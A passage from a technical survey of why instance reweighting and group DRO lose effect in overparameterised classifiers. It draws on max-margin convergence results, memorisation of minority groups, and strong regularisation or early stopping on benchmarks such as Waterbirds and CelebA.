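where $\gamma$ is the smallest margin after scaling the parameters to length 1, and $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how far the target distribution is from the training distribution. For an equal mixture of the Waterbirds groups, the numerator is about 2.7, compared with 1 if there is no shift. Weighting the loss doesn't change this factor, and can only improve the limit by helping the network reach a larger margin in the available time.

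### Data that the model cannot separate

Weights keep some of their effect if a linear model cannot classify every training example correctly. The simplest case is two copies of the same input, $x = 1$, with opposite labels. If the copy with the label +1 has a weight of 10 and the other has a weight of 1, the exponential loss is

$$10\,e^{-\theta} + e^{\theta}.$$

The weighted loss has its minimum at $\theta = \tfrac12\log 10 \approx 1.15$. Swapping the weights moves the minimum to −1.15 and reverses the predicted label. $\theta$ can't grow without limit because that would make the loss on one of the copies very large.

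Xu and colleagues show that every dataset divides into a part that a linear model can separate and a part that it cannot, either of which may be empty. The final parameters are the sum of two vectors, one for each part. The vector for the non-separable part stays finite and depends on the instance weights. The vector for the separable part grows in a max-margin direction that does not depend on the instance weights. The two vectors are perpendicular, so the growing one does not affect predictions for the non-separable examples.

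Even so, the weights affect some predictions only temporarily. Place the two contradictory copies at $(1,0)$ and add a separable point at $(0,1)$ with label +1 and weight 1. Under gradient flow from zero, the classifier's first coordinate settles at 1.15, while its second grows as $\log(1+t)$. Because of the weights, an input at $(-1,\,0)$ permanently gets the label −1. An input at $(-1,\,0.1)$ also gets −1 at first, but its label changes to +1 at about time 100,000, when the second coordinate's contribution to the score exceeds the first's.

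These results agree with Vo's experiment on interlocking crescents, where the weights had a lasting effect only on the model that could not separate the points. They also explain why flipping 5% of the labels did not help in Byrd and Lipton's experiment. A mislabelled dog image is not an exact copy of a correctly labelled one, so a large network can fit both and still separate the data.

### Weights that change during training

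Group DRO updates its weights during training, so results for fixed weights do not automatically apply to it. Zhai and colleagues therefore define *generalised reweighting*, which covers any method that assigns each example a weight at every step and then updates the parameters to reduce the weighted loss. This includes ERM and importance weighting, which keep their weights fixed, as well as CVaR and group DRO, which change them during training.

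For linear models with squared loss, the argument about sums of inputs needs no changes as long as the training loss goes to zero. To guarantee that it does, Zhai and colleagues assume that each example's weight settles at a positive value:

$$w_i^{(t)} \to w_i > 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If the inputs are linearly independent and the step size is small enough, the loss then goes to zero and the method converges to the same parameters as ERM.

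Group DRO can satisfy this assumption even though it is designed to keep shifting weight towards the worst group, because its updates depend on the differences between group losses, which shrink as the model fits the data. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and a loss difference of 0.5 that shrinks by 1% per step, and the step size for the weights is 0.01. The logarithm of the ratio between the weights changes by 0.005 in the first step and by 1% less in each later step. The total change approaches 0.5, so the weights settle at about 0.62 and 0.38.

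This reasoning is less secure with logistic loss, because losses that shrink in proportion to $1/t$ have no finite sum and small differences could keep adding up. Zhai and colleagues did not prove that group DRO meets the assumption for either loss. They observed that the group weights settled in their experiments with six digits, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

If the weights settle at positive values, a linear model trained with logistic loss on linearly independent inputs converges to the max-margin direction, as it does under ERM. Even weights learned together with the classifier seem to lose their influence. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, such weights at first varied with the examples' margins but later all approached the same constant.

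### From linear models to neural networks

For neural networks, the strongest result without a penalty on the parameters concerns squared loss and very wide layers. Zhai and colleagues compare a network with its *linearisation* around the starting parameters $\theta^{(0)}$:

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = f^{(0)}(x) + \big(\theta-\theta^{(0)}\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x).$$

The linearised network is a linear model whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x)$ instead of $x$. If the gradients for the training examples are linearly independent, training can reach only one solution, as before. A very wide network can fit the data with only a slight change to each parameter, so it stays close to its linearisation throughout training.

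The theorem compares two networks with the same starting parameters, one trained with generalised reweighting and one with ERM. The weights must settle at positive values and the step size must be small. If every hidden layer has width $d$, then with high probability over the random starting parameters,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\left|f^{(t)}(x) - f_{\mathrm{ERM}}^{(t)}(x)\right| = O\big(d^{-1/4}\big)$$

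for every test input $x$ of length at most 1. The difference between the two outputs therefore vanishes as the layers get wider. The bound shrinks slowly, since halving it takes layers 16 times as wide.

The networks in this theorem are quite unlike ResNet-50. Their output-layer weights start at zero, so small changes to the earlier layers initially have no effect on the output. The linearised network therefore trains only the output layer, using the random features that the hidden layers compute at the start. Practical networks also learn new features, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that results for very wide networks may not carry over. However, *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites research in which loss weighting affected larger models less than smaller ones, a trend that is at least in the direction the theorem suggests.

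No equivalent theorem covers the most common case, classification with cross-entropy and no penalty. In that case, the parameters and the network's gradients grow without limit, so the network does not stay close to its linearisation. A penalty keeps the parameters finite, which makes it possible again to compare the network with its linearisation.

Other research studies the margins of networks directly, mostly in *homogeneous* networks, where multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. *Position* (2026) cites a study by Lyu and Li in which the margins of networks trained on small images, adjusted for the size of the parameters, kept growing during training. Xu and colleagues prove that as the strength of a penalty shrinks towards zero, the smallest adjusted margin of the best solution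 approaches its maximum regardless of the instance weights.

However, two classifiers can have the same margin and still differ. Soudry and colleagues note that nonlinear networks can have many solutions with the largest margin. Xu and colleagues' result also describes the best solution to the penalised problem, which training may not find. According to Zhao and Thrampoulidis, nobody has proved that gradient descent reaches the best max-margin solution, even in two-layer linear networks.

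In a nonlinear model, weights can permanently change which solution training reaches. Consider a model with one parameter that starts at $\theta = 0$ and has errors of $(\theta^2-1)(\theta+2)$ and $(\theta^2-1)(\theta-2)$ on two training examples. Both $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = 1$ fit the examples exactly, so they are the minimisers of the squared loss under any positive weights, as the zero-loss argument requires. Under gradient flow, however, weights of 10 and 1 lead to $\theta = -1$, and weights of 1 and 10 lead to $\theta = 1$. If the model's output on some new input is $\theta$, the two solutions give that input different labels.

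The training algorithm matters too. Soudry and colleagues found that gradient descent with momentum or random batches still led towards the max-margin direction in their linear experiments. Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, did not converge to that direction in two million epochs. With the related algorithm AdaGrad, the final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. The max-margin theorem therefore cannot rule out that weights keep their effect under adaptive algorithms, although these results do not show that they do.

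Even for linear models, no training run lasts long enough to reach the limit. Zhai and colleagues trained their six-digit model with logistic loss for 10 million epochs, and the directions found by importance weighting and group DRO were still about 0.06 away from the ERM direction, an angle of roughly 3°. Training stopped because the loss had become so small that the computer rounded it to zero. An angle of 3° would change few predictions, but a network trained for a normal number of epochs may be much further from its limit.

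The theorems are compatible with group DRO's 17-point advantage on Waterbirds after 300 epochs. The Waterbirds network was nonlinear, learned its own features and had a small L2 penalty, and any one of these could let the weights affect the final model.

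## Why the solution that remains relies on the spurious feature

If the max-margin classifier recognised birds by their shape, it would not matter much that instance weights have no effect on it. Which features it uses depends on the training data and on how easily the model can memorise. The convergence results do not establish which features those are, but Sagawa and colleagues examined both factors in their 2020 paper.

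### Model size and worst-group error

The researchers trained models with inverse-frequency group weights and varied only their size. For CelebA, they increased the width of a ten-layer residual network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, multiplied the resulting features by a random matrix, set negative values to zero and fitted a logistic regression to these *random features*. The size of this model is the number of random features, which ranged from 1 to 10,000.

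Larger models had lower average test error on both datasets, but higher worst-group error. The table shows worst-group test errors for the same kinds of models trained with and without weights. The last row comes from a simulation described below.

| Dataset | Best small model, weighted | Models that fit all training data, weighted | Unweighted, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | rises to over 60% | over 50% |
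| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 random features) | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

The two small image models had not fitted their training data, with worst-group training errors of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. Weighting helped these models a great deal but hardly helped large ones.

The large models did worst on blond men and on waterbirds on land, the smallest groups, although they classified every training example in these groups correctly. The small models used patterns that work reasonably well in every group. A large model could have used the same patterns and memorised only the training examples that did not fit them.

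### A simulation with adjustable features

To find out which properties of the data matter, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training examples, each with 100 core and 100 spurious numbers. Each core number is the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with variance 100, and each spurious number is the spurious attribute (also +1 or −1) plus noise with variance 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the examples.

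Averaging the 100 core numbers reduces the variance of the noise to 1, so the sign of the average gives the wrong label 16% of the time. The average of the spurious numbers predicts the attribute almost perfectly.

When the majority and minority groups were the same size, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model. Large models did worse than small ones only if the spurious features were at least as informative as the core features. Making the spurious features more informative hardly affected the small models.

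As a control, the researchers removed the attribute from the spurious numbers, leaving only noise. A large model then had the lowest worst-group error, so size alone did not cause the failure.

### The cost of memorisation

The max-margin classifier points in the same direction as the shortest parameter vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Memorising examples makes this vector longer. We can see this in a linear model with added *noise features*, which are random numbers that differ between examples and are unrelated to the label.

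When noise features far outnumber examples, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the parameters therefore changes the margin of that example and almost no other. If the noise vector has squared length $\sigma^2$, raising the margin by $\delta$ requires adding $\delta/\sigma^2$ times that vector, which increases the squared length of the parameter vector by $\delta^2/\sigma^2$.

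In the simulated data, a model that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise the minority examples, which are 300 of the 3,000 (10%). A model that uses only the core feature has to memorise the examples on which that feature is wrong, which are about 480 (16%). The spurious feature requires less memorisation, so it gives the shorter vector. If the minority made up more than 16% of the data, the core feature would require less.

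This count is approximate, because some examples need a larger correction than others and a model can combine both features. For perpendicular noise vectors with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the shortest vector has a squared length of about 1,080 using the spurious feature alone, 1,390 using the core feature alone, and 670 using both.

The combined solution has a coefficient of about 0.68 on the spurious feature and 0.57 on the core feature. The margin of a new minority example is then $0.57(1+z) - 0.68$, where $z$ is standard normal noise, and it is negative 58% of the time. This error rate is close to the worst-group error of about 55% that Sagawa and colleagues measured in large random-feature models, which they found behave much like linear models with noise features. If the groups are the same size, the spurious coefficient is zero by symmetry and the error is 16%.

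### A theorem about the max-margin classifier

Sagawa and colleagues also prove that the max-margin classifier can fail in this linear model. The theorem assumes that:

- the majority makes up at least $1 - 1/2001$ of the training data;
- there are at least 100 minority examples;
- the noise in the core feature has a variance of at least 1, while the spurious feature has very little noise;
- $\sigma^2$ is at most $n_{\mathrm{maj}}/600^2$, where $n_{\mathrm{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples.

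With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. Without noise features, weighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below 1/4, given unlimited data, a core variance of exactly 1 and a noiseless spurious feature. In this second case, equal group weights make the spurious feature uninformative, so the model uses only the core feature and is wrong 16% of the time.

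The proof of the first part compares two kinds of solutions. Proposition 1 says that some parameter vector $w_{\mathrm{spu}}$ fits all the training data without the core feature, and Proposition 2 applies to every vector $w_{\mathrm{core}}$ that fits the data without the spurious feature:

$$\|w_{\mathrm{spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\mathrm{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

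Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ is the number of all examples, and the $\gamma$s are constants.

The proof of Proposition 1 sets the spurious coefficient to 1.3125. The spurious feature is always within 0.2 of the attribute, so every majority example has a margin of at least 1.05. Minority examples have margins as low as −1.575, and adding a correction of 2.61 from each example's noise vector raises them above 1. The proof of Proposition 2 shows that the core feature leaves at least a fixed share of all examples short of the required margin, however large its coefficient.

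The full proof covers solutions that use both features by showing that the max-margin classifier memorises at most 1 in 200 majority examples. The core feature is too noisy to fit the other majority examples without the spurious feature.

At the required ratio of majority to minority examples, Waterbirds would have two or three minority images instead of 240, and a dataset with 100 minority examples would need more than 200,000 examples in total. But the simulation shows the same failure with a minority of 10%, so the extreme ratio probably reflects loose constants in the proof.

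The assumption that the core feature is noisy is a more serious limitation. In Waterbirds, a bird's species determines its label, apart from a few labelling errors. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold, and suggest that a core feature might be accurate but need a parameter vector with a larger norm.

### Core features that determine the label perfectly

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this case in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In the simplest example, the core feature equals the label, and the spurious feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. The four possible inputs form a square, and the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature however strongly it correlates with the label.

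Real examples vary in difficulty, however. When the researchers fitted max-margin classifiers to images of handwritten digits using only core features, the parameter vector grew longer as they added training examples. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more unusual examples. Separating a small minority group therefore takes a shorter vector than separating the whole dataset, a difference they call a *geometric skew*.

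Suppose each feature value is multiplied by the label, so that positive values favour the correct class. The hardest majority example has a core value of 0.5 and a spurious value of 1, and the hardest minority example has a core value of 3 and a spurious value of −1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a coefficient of 2 to give both examples a margin of at least 1, so its parameter vector has a squared length of 4. The max-margin solution has coefficients of 4/7 on the core feature and 5/7 on the spurious feature, which give both examples a margin of exactly 1 with a squared length of only about 0.84. It misclassifies a new minority example with a core value of 1, even though that is twice the core value of the hardest majority example.

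Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the spurious coefficient $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$. Let $r$ be the length of the shortest core-only vector that separates the minority, divided by the length of the shortest one that separates all the data. If the spurious value is always +1 or −1, then

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_{\mathrm{sp}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

For $r = 0.04$ the coefficient is at least 0.6, so reversing the spurious value of a majority example lowers its margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any example with a margin of 1. As $r$ approaches 1, the upper bound falls to zero.

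Whether a model uses a perfect core feature also depends on how much noise in the input it can use to memorise examples. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a model on data where the majority group made up 90% of examples and the spurious feature was five times as large as the core feature. Without noise features, ERM learned the spurious feature first, then switched to the core feature to fit the minority. With noise features, it memorised the minority examples and continued to use the spurious feature.

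A calculation for the shortest separating vector shows where the change occurs. Let the core feature equal the label, and let the spurious feature be so large that using it adds almost nothing to the length of the vector. If the majority's share is $\rho$ and each of the $n$ noise vectors has squared length $S$, the margin of a new minority example is

$$\frac{A - (2\rho - 1)}{1 + A}, \qquad A = \frac{4\rho(1-\rho)\,n}{S}.$$

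With 1,000 examples and a majority of 90%, the margin falls from 0.61 at $S = 100$ to −0.74 at $S = 10{,}000$, changing sign at $S = 450$. Longer noise vectors make the examples easier to memorise, so the model can fit them while relying less on the core feature.

Bayat and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with a vanishingly small L2 penalty. The classifier relies only on the core feature when there are no noise features, but predicts the spurious attribute for every new example when there are. The theorem requires the number of noise features to be much larger than $\log n$, which seems too weak, because a linear model cannot memorise a large minority if it has far fewer noise features than minority examples.

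The researchers also looked for memorisation in an ERM network trained on Waterbirds. For each training image, they estimated how much the probability of the correct label would fall if the image were left out of training. The drop was larger in the minority groups, which suggests that the network memorised more of those images. But memorisation is not always harmful: in a regression task with noisy targets, one of their models learned the true curve and used example-specific details only to fit the noise.

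Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, analyse this kind of memorisation in models that are linear in a fixed set of features. They use "spurious" for details unrelated to the label, such as a random background. Let $f(b)$ be the model's output for such a detail on its own, $x$ the full training example, $y$ its label, and $f_{-}$ the same model trained without that example. Then

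$$f(b) = f_{-}(b) + \gamma\,\big(y - f_{-}(x)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ measures how similar the detail is to the full example in the model's features. If the model would have predicted the label anyway, it memorises almost nothing. A classifier that relies on the shortcut makes its largest errors on minority examples, so it memorises these most.

### Reliance that starts early in training

In the square dataset, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious value no weight, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier trained with gradient descent still used it after long training. Suppose the spurious value matches the label in a share $p$ of the examples. With the exponential loss and gradient flow from zero, the spurious coefficient approaches $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, or about 1.47 for $p = 0.95$. The core coefficient grows without limit, but only in proportion to the logarithm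 of training time. Nagarajan and colleagues call this second cause of failure a *statistical skew*.

The equations are essentially the same as in the earlier two-point example, with the group shares as weights. Inverse-frequency weights would cancel the shares and keep the spurious coefficient at zero from the start. Weighting can therefore correct a statistical skew, but it has no effect on a geometric skew once training has converged.

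To isolate the statistical skew in networks, the researchers made two copies of every image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that didn't. They then duplicated the matching copies until they were ten times as common as the others. Duplication does not change the max-margin classifier, but it made networks rely more on the spurious feature for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

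Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for early reliance in very wide networks trained with ERM:

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the majority's share of the data. If the condition holds, the outputs for majority and minority examples at first separate in the way that SPARE exploits. On Waterbirds $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.9, so the background only has to be about 11% stronger than the bird. With equal group weights the effective $\alpha$ would be one half, and the condition could not hold.

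Bombari and Mondelli (2025) find in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that, in regression with squared loss, a very wide model can rely on a spurious feature because it behaves as if it had an L2 penalty. If the label depends only on the core feature, unpenalised linear regression with more examples than parameters gives the spurious feature a coefficient of zero on average. An L2 penalty moves some weight to the spurious feature, because splitting weight between two correlated features makes the parameter vector shorter. With two features that have a correlation of 0.9, unlimited data and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the core coefficient falls from 1 to 0.725 and the spurious one rises from 0 to 0.225.

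The researchers prove that a very wide random-feature model trained without a penalty makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with one. The strength of this implied penalty depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function applied to each random feature. In their simulation it was about 0.05 for a common function (tanh) and 0.005 for a nearly linear one. With the nearly linear function, the model relied on the spurious feature almost not at all. They also show that, under certain conditions, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases this reliance. They analyse only unweighted training, so their results do not show how a penalty interacts with group weights.

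### Larger models trained without group weights

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reach an apparently different conclusion. They trained three families of image networks and BERT with ordinary ERM, varying depth, width and whether the networks were pretrained. Larger models did not do noticeably worse on the worst group in any comparison. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and worst-group error on Waterbirds was about 18% lower for ResNet-152 than for the much smaller ResNet-18. Size made little difference on CelebA or for networks trained from scratch.

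These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that larger models lost the benefit of group weights. Pham and colleagues trained without such weights, and the unweighted models in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments did badly at every size. Pham and colleagues also trained their networks until they fitted nearly all of the training data, so most of their comparisons are between models that could already memorise the minority examples.

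The two studies also increased model size in different ways. More random projections of fixed features make it easier to memorise images but add no new information about the bird. A larger pretrained network may represent the bird more accurately, so it would have fewer examples left to memorise if it relied on the core feature. Pham and colleagues suggest pretraining may explain the improvement, but they did not test why. LaBonte and colleagues saw a similar trend in pretrained networks with suitably balanced classes.

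Even so, Pham and colleagues report that the ERM models had worst-group accuracies of only 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA, far below those of group DRO. They recommend larger pretrained models only when group labels are unavailable, and group DRO otherwise.

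## Strong regularisation and early stopping

When a network fits every training example, there are no training errors for the instance weights to shift from one group to another. If something prevents a perfect fit, the network gets some examples wrong, and the weights influence which ones. The two usual ways to prevent a perfect fit are a strong L2 penalty, which keeps the parameters small, and *early stopping*, which ends training before the network has memorised the data.

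The earlier regression with two correlated features shows how strong regularisation and early stopping work. The core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of examples. A core coefficient of 1 and a spurious coefficient of 0 fit every example, so without a penalty, reweighting the examples doesn't change the solution. The table shows the coefficients that minimise the squared loss plus an L2 penalty, first for ERM and then with weights that make the majority and the minority count equally. The "minority output" is the model's output for a minority example with the label +1, which should be 1.

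| Penalty | ERM: core, spurious | ERM: minority output | Equal weights: core, spurious | Equal weights: minority output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.999, 0.000 | 0.999 | 1.000, 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.725, 0.225 | 0.50 | 0.909, 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.373, 0.282 | 0.09 | 0.500, 0 | 0.50 |

The weights have almost no effect with the smallest penalty but raise the minority output more than fivefold with the largest. Without the weights, the penalty is harmful because it moves the ERM model towards the spurious feature.

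Early stopping has a similar effect. Under gradient flow from zero without a penalty, the minority output at time 1 is 0.10 for ERM and 0.63 with equal weights. By time 100, both are above 0.999.

### Group DRO with a strong penalty or few epochs

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested strong regularisation and early stopping with both ERM and group DRO. They raised the penalty coefficient for ResNet-50 from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, where 0.1 was enough to control overfitting. In separate runs, they kept the standard settings but stopped training early. They trained the image networks for one epoch, instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and BERT for three epochs instead of 20. One epoch is about 38 parameter updates on Waterbirds and about 1,270 on CelebA.

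| Dataset and remedy | Worst group, training: ERM | Worst group, training: DRO | Worst group, test: ERM | Worst group, test: DRO | Average, test: ERM | Average, test: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
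| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Some early-stopped networks have lower training accuracy than test accuracy, presumably because training accuracy is measured over the whole epoch, including the first steps, when the network had learned very little.

With strong regularisation or early stopping, group DRO has far higher worst-group accuracy than ERM. On CelebA and MultiNLI, most of the difference comes from group DRO improving on the 41.1% and 66.4% it reached with standard settings. On Waterbirds, group DRO had already reached 76.9%, so regularisation added only 8 or 9 points. The gap there is so wide mainly because ERM fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping.

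Regularised ERM does worse because it cannot fit every training example, and errors on a small group add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, it correctly classified only 20 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, yet its average test accuracy was still 95.7%. Without the penalty, ERM fits all 56, and some of what it learns from them evidently generalises to new images. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut is weak, early stopping did not hurt ERM.

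The kind of penalty also matters. *Elastic Representation* (2025) penalises the network's learned representation of the images instead of its parameters. On CelebA, accuracy for blond people rose as this penalty was strengthened and eventually exceeded the average accuracy. ERM with an ordinary L2 penalty did significantly worse on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues tried seven L2 penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 10 on BERT, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty. They do not explain why. Early stopping did help, and it required no unusual settings, since BERT's developers had suggested training for three epochs.

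The image experiments with a strong penalty also used a lower learning rate (step size). Because the penalty interacts with batch normalisation, they used the highest rate that kept training stable, which was 100 times lower than the standard rate on Waterbirds and 10 times lower on CelebA. Slower training may therefore account for some of the effect.

### Adjusting for the size of each group

Even with a strong penalty, networks generalise less well on small groups. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, test accuracy for landbirds on land was only 1.0 point below training accuracy. For waterbirds on land, test accuracy was 84.6%, the lowest of any group and 15.4 points below training accuracy, so the network must still have classified all 56 training images in that group correctly.

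Group DRO minimises the largest training loss, but the aim is a low test loss. For each group, the test loss is the training loss $L_g(\theta)$ plus a generalisation gap $\delta_g$, so the ideal objective would be the largest value of $L_g(\theta)+\delta_g$. The gap is unknown during training. Sagawa and colleagues replace it with $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, because theoretical bounds on such gaps often shrink with the square root of the number of examples. This gives the *group-adjusted* objective

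$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

With $C = 2$, the added term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The two sums are equal when the training loss on waterbirds on land is 0.23 lower than on landbirds on land. The terms would have no effect in ERM because they would only add a constant to the average loss.

With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, removing more than a third of the worst-group errors, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, average accuracy hardly changed (93.5% to 93.4%). Worst-group accuracy there rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, a gain smaller than the 2.3-point standard error reported for a similar network.

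The theory does not give a value for the constant $C$, so $C$ was tuned over the whole numbers from 0 to 5. On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. With $C = 4$, the network did better on small groups at the expense of large ones.

### How strong the penalty must be

Zhai and colleagues (2022) studied how a penalty affects the result that all reweighting methods converge to the ERM solution. Their penalty, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\|^2$, pulls the parameters towards their starting values. The penalty used by Sagawa and colleagues pulls them towards zero, which is a different point for a pretrained network.

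For a linear model with squared loss and fixed weights, the solution is

$$\theta^* = \theta^{(0)} + \big(XQX^\top + \mu I\big)^{-1} XQ\,\big(Y - f^{(0)}(X)\big),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, $Q$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights, and $Y - f^{(0)}(X)$ contains the model's errors at the start. The weights in $Q$ now affect the solution. If the inputs are linearly independent, this effect disappears as $\mu$ approaches zero.

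A weak penalty therefore changes little, and Zhai and colleagues make this precise with a bound. The penalty's gradient is proportional to how far the parameters have moved, so the total movement is still a linear combination of the training inputs. The outputs on the training examples then determine the parameters, and if those outputs are close to the labels, the parameters are close to the ERM solution. A squared loss of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to an error of $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so the bound contains a square root.

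The theorem covers very wide networks in which every hidden layer has width $d$. If the training loss ends up below $\varepsilon$, then with high probability

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\left|f_{\mathrm{reg}}^{(t)}(x) - f_{\mathrm{ERM}}^{(t)}(x)\right| = O\big(d^{-1/4} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

for every input of length at most 1. Here $f_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is the network trained with reweighting and a penalty, and $f_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is the same network trained by ERM without one.

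For a linear model, the argument above limits the difference to at most $\sqrt{2n\varepsilon/\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between training inputs. With 4,795 examples, $\lambda_{\min} = 1$ and a training loss of 0.0001, this limit is about 1, which is the distance from the decision boundary to a label. So for a dataset of this size, a very low training loss does not by itself guarantee that the weights have no effect.

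Zhai and colleagues repeated their experiment on six images of handwritten digits at two penalty strengths. At $\mu = 0.1$, the training losses still fell to nearly zero, and ERM, importance weighting and group DRO converged to almost the same parameters. At $\mu = 10$, the losses stayed above zero and the three methods reached different parameters. This confirms that the methods can differ when the penalty is strong enough, but six training images are too few to show whether the difference improves accuracy in a minority group.

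The theorem for logistic loss compares the signs of the outputs, and assumes that the weights settle at positive values. Let $f_{\mathrm{MM}}(x)$ be the output of the max-margin classifier for the linearised network. If the training loss ends up below $\varepsilon$, the regularised network eventually predicts the same label as this classifier wherever

$$|f_{\mathrm{MM}}(x)| > \frac{K}{\sqrt{-\log 2\varepsilon}}$$

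for some constant $K$. This threshold falls very slowly. Halving it from its value at a loss of 0.01 requires a loss of about 0.00000008. Inputs near the decision boundary can therefore get a different label even when the training loss is tiny.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that a penalty must significantly lower training performance to make a difference. Their theorems are about the loss, however, and accuracy need not fall much. On Waterbirds, group DRO with the strong penalty still had an average training accuracy of 99.1%. Small parameters keep the margins small, so the loss can stay well above zero on examples that the network classifies correctly.

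Neither theorem covers early stopping, because both describe networks trained for an unlimited time. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this and cite benchmark studies in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ERM in real applications, even with early stopping.

### Choosing the penalty and the stopping time

Regularisation restores the influence of the instance weights, but the size of that influence depends on the strength of the penalty. In the two-feature example, the same weights raise the minority output by 0.1% under one penalty and more than fivefold under another. Byrd and Lipton had raised this objection to their own L2 result. No formula gives the right penalty or stopping time, so practitioners have to find both by trial.

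Choosing the regularisation strength and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, as Sagawa and colleagues did, requires a group label for every validation example. Idrissi and colleagues conclude from their experiments that group information matters most for this choice and less during training.

Group DRO already needs group labels for its training data, so the main difficulty in tuning is having enough validation examples from the smallest groups. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, and a single image would change the group's accuracy by 7 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on such a set would probably be harder and noisier.

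The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* shows how unreliable model selection can be when minority groups have few validation images. Most of its datasets had only eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. The researchers applied group DRO to networks that ERM had already biased, and tried five penalty strengths, of which 0.1 was generally best. They selected models by the average of the four group accuracies. With two images, a group's validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If ten models each classify half of a minority group correctly and make independent mistakes, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gets both validation images right.

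The study tested group DRO with true group labels and with labels inferred by clustering heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. In a dataset of tissue images, the hospital's staining colour served as a shortcut for diagnosing cancer. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with true labels, but lowered it to 38.6% with inferred ones. In a dataset of smiling and unsmiling faces with a watermark as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with inferred labels but only 4.8% with true ones, although just 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. The study attributes such reversals to the tiny validation groups.

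### Selection without group labels

Average validation accuracy can be a good guide for model selection if the validation data do not share the bias. Jo and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with POTER, which reweights training data using a reference set from the validation data. Worst-group accuracy was 90.9% with group labels, and 89.3% when they instead used the whole validation set as the reference and selected by mean accuracy on it. They suggest that this works when the validation data are representative of the test data. However, the Waterbirds validation set was already balanced within each class, which requires knowing the backgrounds. The result may also not extend to other methods, since Just Train Twice lost 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy.

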